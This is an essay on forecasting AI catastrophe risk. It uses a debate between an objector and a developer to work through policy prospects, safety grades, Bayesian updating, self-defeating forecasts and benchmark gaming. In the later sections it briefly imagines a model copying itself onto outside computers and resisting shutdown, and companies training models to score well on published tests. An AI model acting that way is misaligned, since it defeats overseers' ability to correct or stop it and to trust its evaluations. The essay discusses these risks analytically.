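Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter in which AISI said there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

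The letter's writers also said they were highly uncertain. Inc. Russia noted that they admitted shortages of computing power or data might slow progress, and that many of their figures came from the developers' own estimates.

A G20 compact might be worth having but still not satisfy Ines, because countries often sign compacts that don't bind them to anything. The leaders won't meet until November 2027, which would leave about a year to turn a statement of principles into a treaty with inspectors. Trump has already told the UN that he opposes global control of AI. Ines gives her forecast a 5 per cent chance of coming true.

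National laws look more promising. By early December members of Congress had produced three serious bills on frontier AI, one still a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The White House also gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If one of the bills passes, America will be much closer to meeting Ines's legal condition, but China and Britain must meet it too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

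Companies' own promises have been a poor substitute so far. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in July. Anthropic did best overall, with a C+. On existential safety, the category closest to Ines's worry, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade of D+, and six of the nine companies failed. The reviewers also found that four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built anything lasting to replace it.

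The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so Walter may think it picked strict graders. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that a grade doesn't certify how safely a particular model behaves, because it reflects a company's policies and openness as well as its technical work.

### What each result would change

Imagine 100 possible futures in which AGI arrives by the end of 2032. On Ines and Walter's even odds, humanity is unready in 50 of them, and 30 of those include a costly break-in by 2028 (60 per cent of 50). Of the 50 futures in which humanity is ready, 10 include one. So if the break-in happens, they are in one of 40 futures, 30 of which find humanity unready, and the chance of being unready rises from 50 per cent to 75. This is Bayes' theorem:

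0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If 2027 passes without such a break-in, they are in one of the other 60 futures. Humanity is unready in 20 of those, so the chance falls to 33 per cent.

The same calculation works for the other forecasts, starting from 50 per cent each time:

| Forecast | Chance if humanity will be unready | Chance if it will be ready | Chance of being unready if it comes true | And if it doesn't |
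|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly break-in | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Misleading tests | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| Binding agreement | 1% | 9% | 10% | 52% |

Accurate tests would be very good news, and a treaty would be even better. But objectors hardly expected a treaty, so each year without one adds almost no support to their case.

Ines also has to forecast a costly break-in at 40 per cent, because one happens in 40 of the 100 futures in the table. If she calls it almost certain on television, she contradicts her own numbers. She also can't give several results full weight if they have a common cause. Poor oversight at a single company might produce both the break-in and the misleading tests, so she would be counting the same failure twice.

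### Agreeing on every number

If the break-in happens, Ines and Walter will both think there is a 75 per cent chance that humanity will be unready, which puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 16 per cent (0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4). Ines will think Walter should stop, but he will plan to carry on. They agree on every probability, but she would accept a risk of up to 5 per cent and he would accept up to 30.

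Ines would withdraw her objection, but only if nearly everything went right. The risk would have to fall to 5 per cent, which means she would have to become about 94 per cent sure that humanity will be ready. If there were no costly break-in and the tests turned out to be accurate, but nobody signed a treaty, the risk would still be 5.3 per cent, even if she gave every result full weight. With a treaty as well, it would be 4.1 per cent.

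None of these results could change what Walter does, however closely he follows the news about safety tests. Even if he were certain that humanity would be unready, the risk would be only 20 per cent, well below his limit.

He could still name something that would make him raise the 20 per cent itself. Suppose he says he will stop if evaluators find a model that has copied itself onto outside computers and resisted a month of attempts to shut it down. Ines then knows what to watch for. If it happens and he finds a reason to continue, she and his employees will know that he has broken his commitment.

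They still disagree about the moral premise. Ines thinks it is wrong to run more than a 5 per cent risk of killing a tenth of humanity, while he sets the limit at 30 per cent. They can't decide which limit to choose by testing AI models. Ines should also bring back the condition she set aside, about what goals to give the machines. If she would object to any risk that people hadn't agreed to, she should say so instead of arguing about percentages that don't matter to her.

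### Smoke alarms and unheeded warnings

Homes with smoke alarms have fewer deadly fires, partly because people who buy alarms also tend to be careful with cigarettes. Fitting an alarm in a careless smoker's bedroom may therefore help less than the statistics suggest. Similarly, Ines's figures of 20 and 4 per cent don't imply that making humanity meet her conditions would cut the risk by 16 points. Governments that managed to inspect laboratories would probably trust one another more than today's do, and might be safer for that reason. A law that imposed inspections without that trust might achieve much less, or drive the work into secret programmes.

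A legislator needs to know what a particular law would do. The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts conditional on a policy, which come closer to telling them this. But forecasters may treat the passing of a law as a sign that politicians were already worried, so they should state what they assume about everything else.

Warnings can also prevent what they predict. If companies read Ines's forecast about break-ins and secure their agents, the break-ins may never happen, and Walter will call her an alarmist. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes this as one of three "persuasion paradoxes" about superintelligence. A very convincing argument that superintelligence will kill everyone would probably make people act to prevent that.

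Ines can deal with this by making her forecast conditional. It might apply only if the leading companies haven't let outsiders test their agents' security by the middle of 2027. She has to write the condition down beforehand, because otherwise she could excuse every failed prediction by claiming that somebody must have listened.

Other forecasts help to bring about what they predict. If American and Chinese officials both read that a treaty has a 5 per cent chance, neither side may think it worth sending its best negotiators. A laboratory's directors may be willing to stop if they expect a rival to stop. They will carry on if they read that it won't, and the rival's directors may be reading the same forecast. Forecasters usually ask how likely the rival is to stop, but a low answer may mean only that nobody has made it an offer that both sides can verify. It would be more useful to ask how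 likely the rival is to stop if it gets such an offer.

### When a measure becomes a target

Companies like to do well on public rankings, and Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that its figures will start a "race to the top" on safety. They may, but a company can also improve its score without improving what the score is meant to measure, for example by training its models on tasks very similar to the published tests.

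Ines's own testing condition has a worse flaw, because a model that ignored every warning, both in tests and in real use, would meet it. She needs to add a minimum rate of safe behaviour in real use. She should also let outsiders choose the test cases, which should stay secret until the model is finished.

Some tests are solved too quickly to become targets. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest cyberattack test, which simulates the network of a company with sensitive research. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes the institute as saying "it was solved the first time we used it". A forecast that some model would pass that test by the end of 2028 would have been useless within days. Ines's forecast about real-world damage won't become useless in this way.

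### What nobody thought to watch

In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, as Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*. The designers understood the bomb better than anyone else, but they missed a reaction inside it because they assumed that one form of the lithium would contribute almost nothing.

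Nielsen thinks people should expect to do worse with a superintelligence, because it will see possibilities that they don't. He notes that if we can already describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. So when a sceptic asks for a detailed scenario, the objector can offer only ones a person could think of, and she may not want to publish even those.

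An objector can't use this to support whatever probability she likes, because if nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do, nobody can foresee that it would kill us. But Ines's list includes only things she was able to imagine, so every item on it could turn out well while the danger came from something she left out.

Her 4 per cent estimate of the risk once humanity is ready has to cover such surprises. If Nielsen's argument persuaded her to raise it to 6, her estimate would stay above her limit of 5 per cent, whatever the tests showed and whoever signed a treaty. Her objection would then become a call for a permanent ban, and she should tell Walter so before he spends years trying to meet her conditions.
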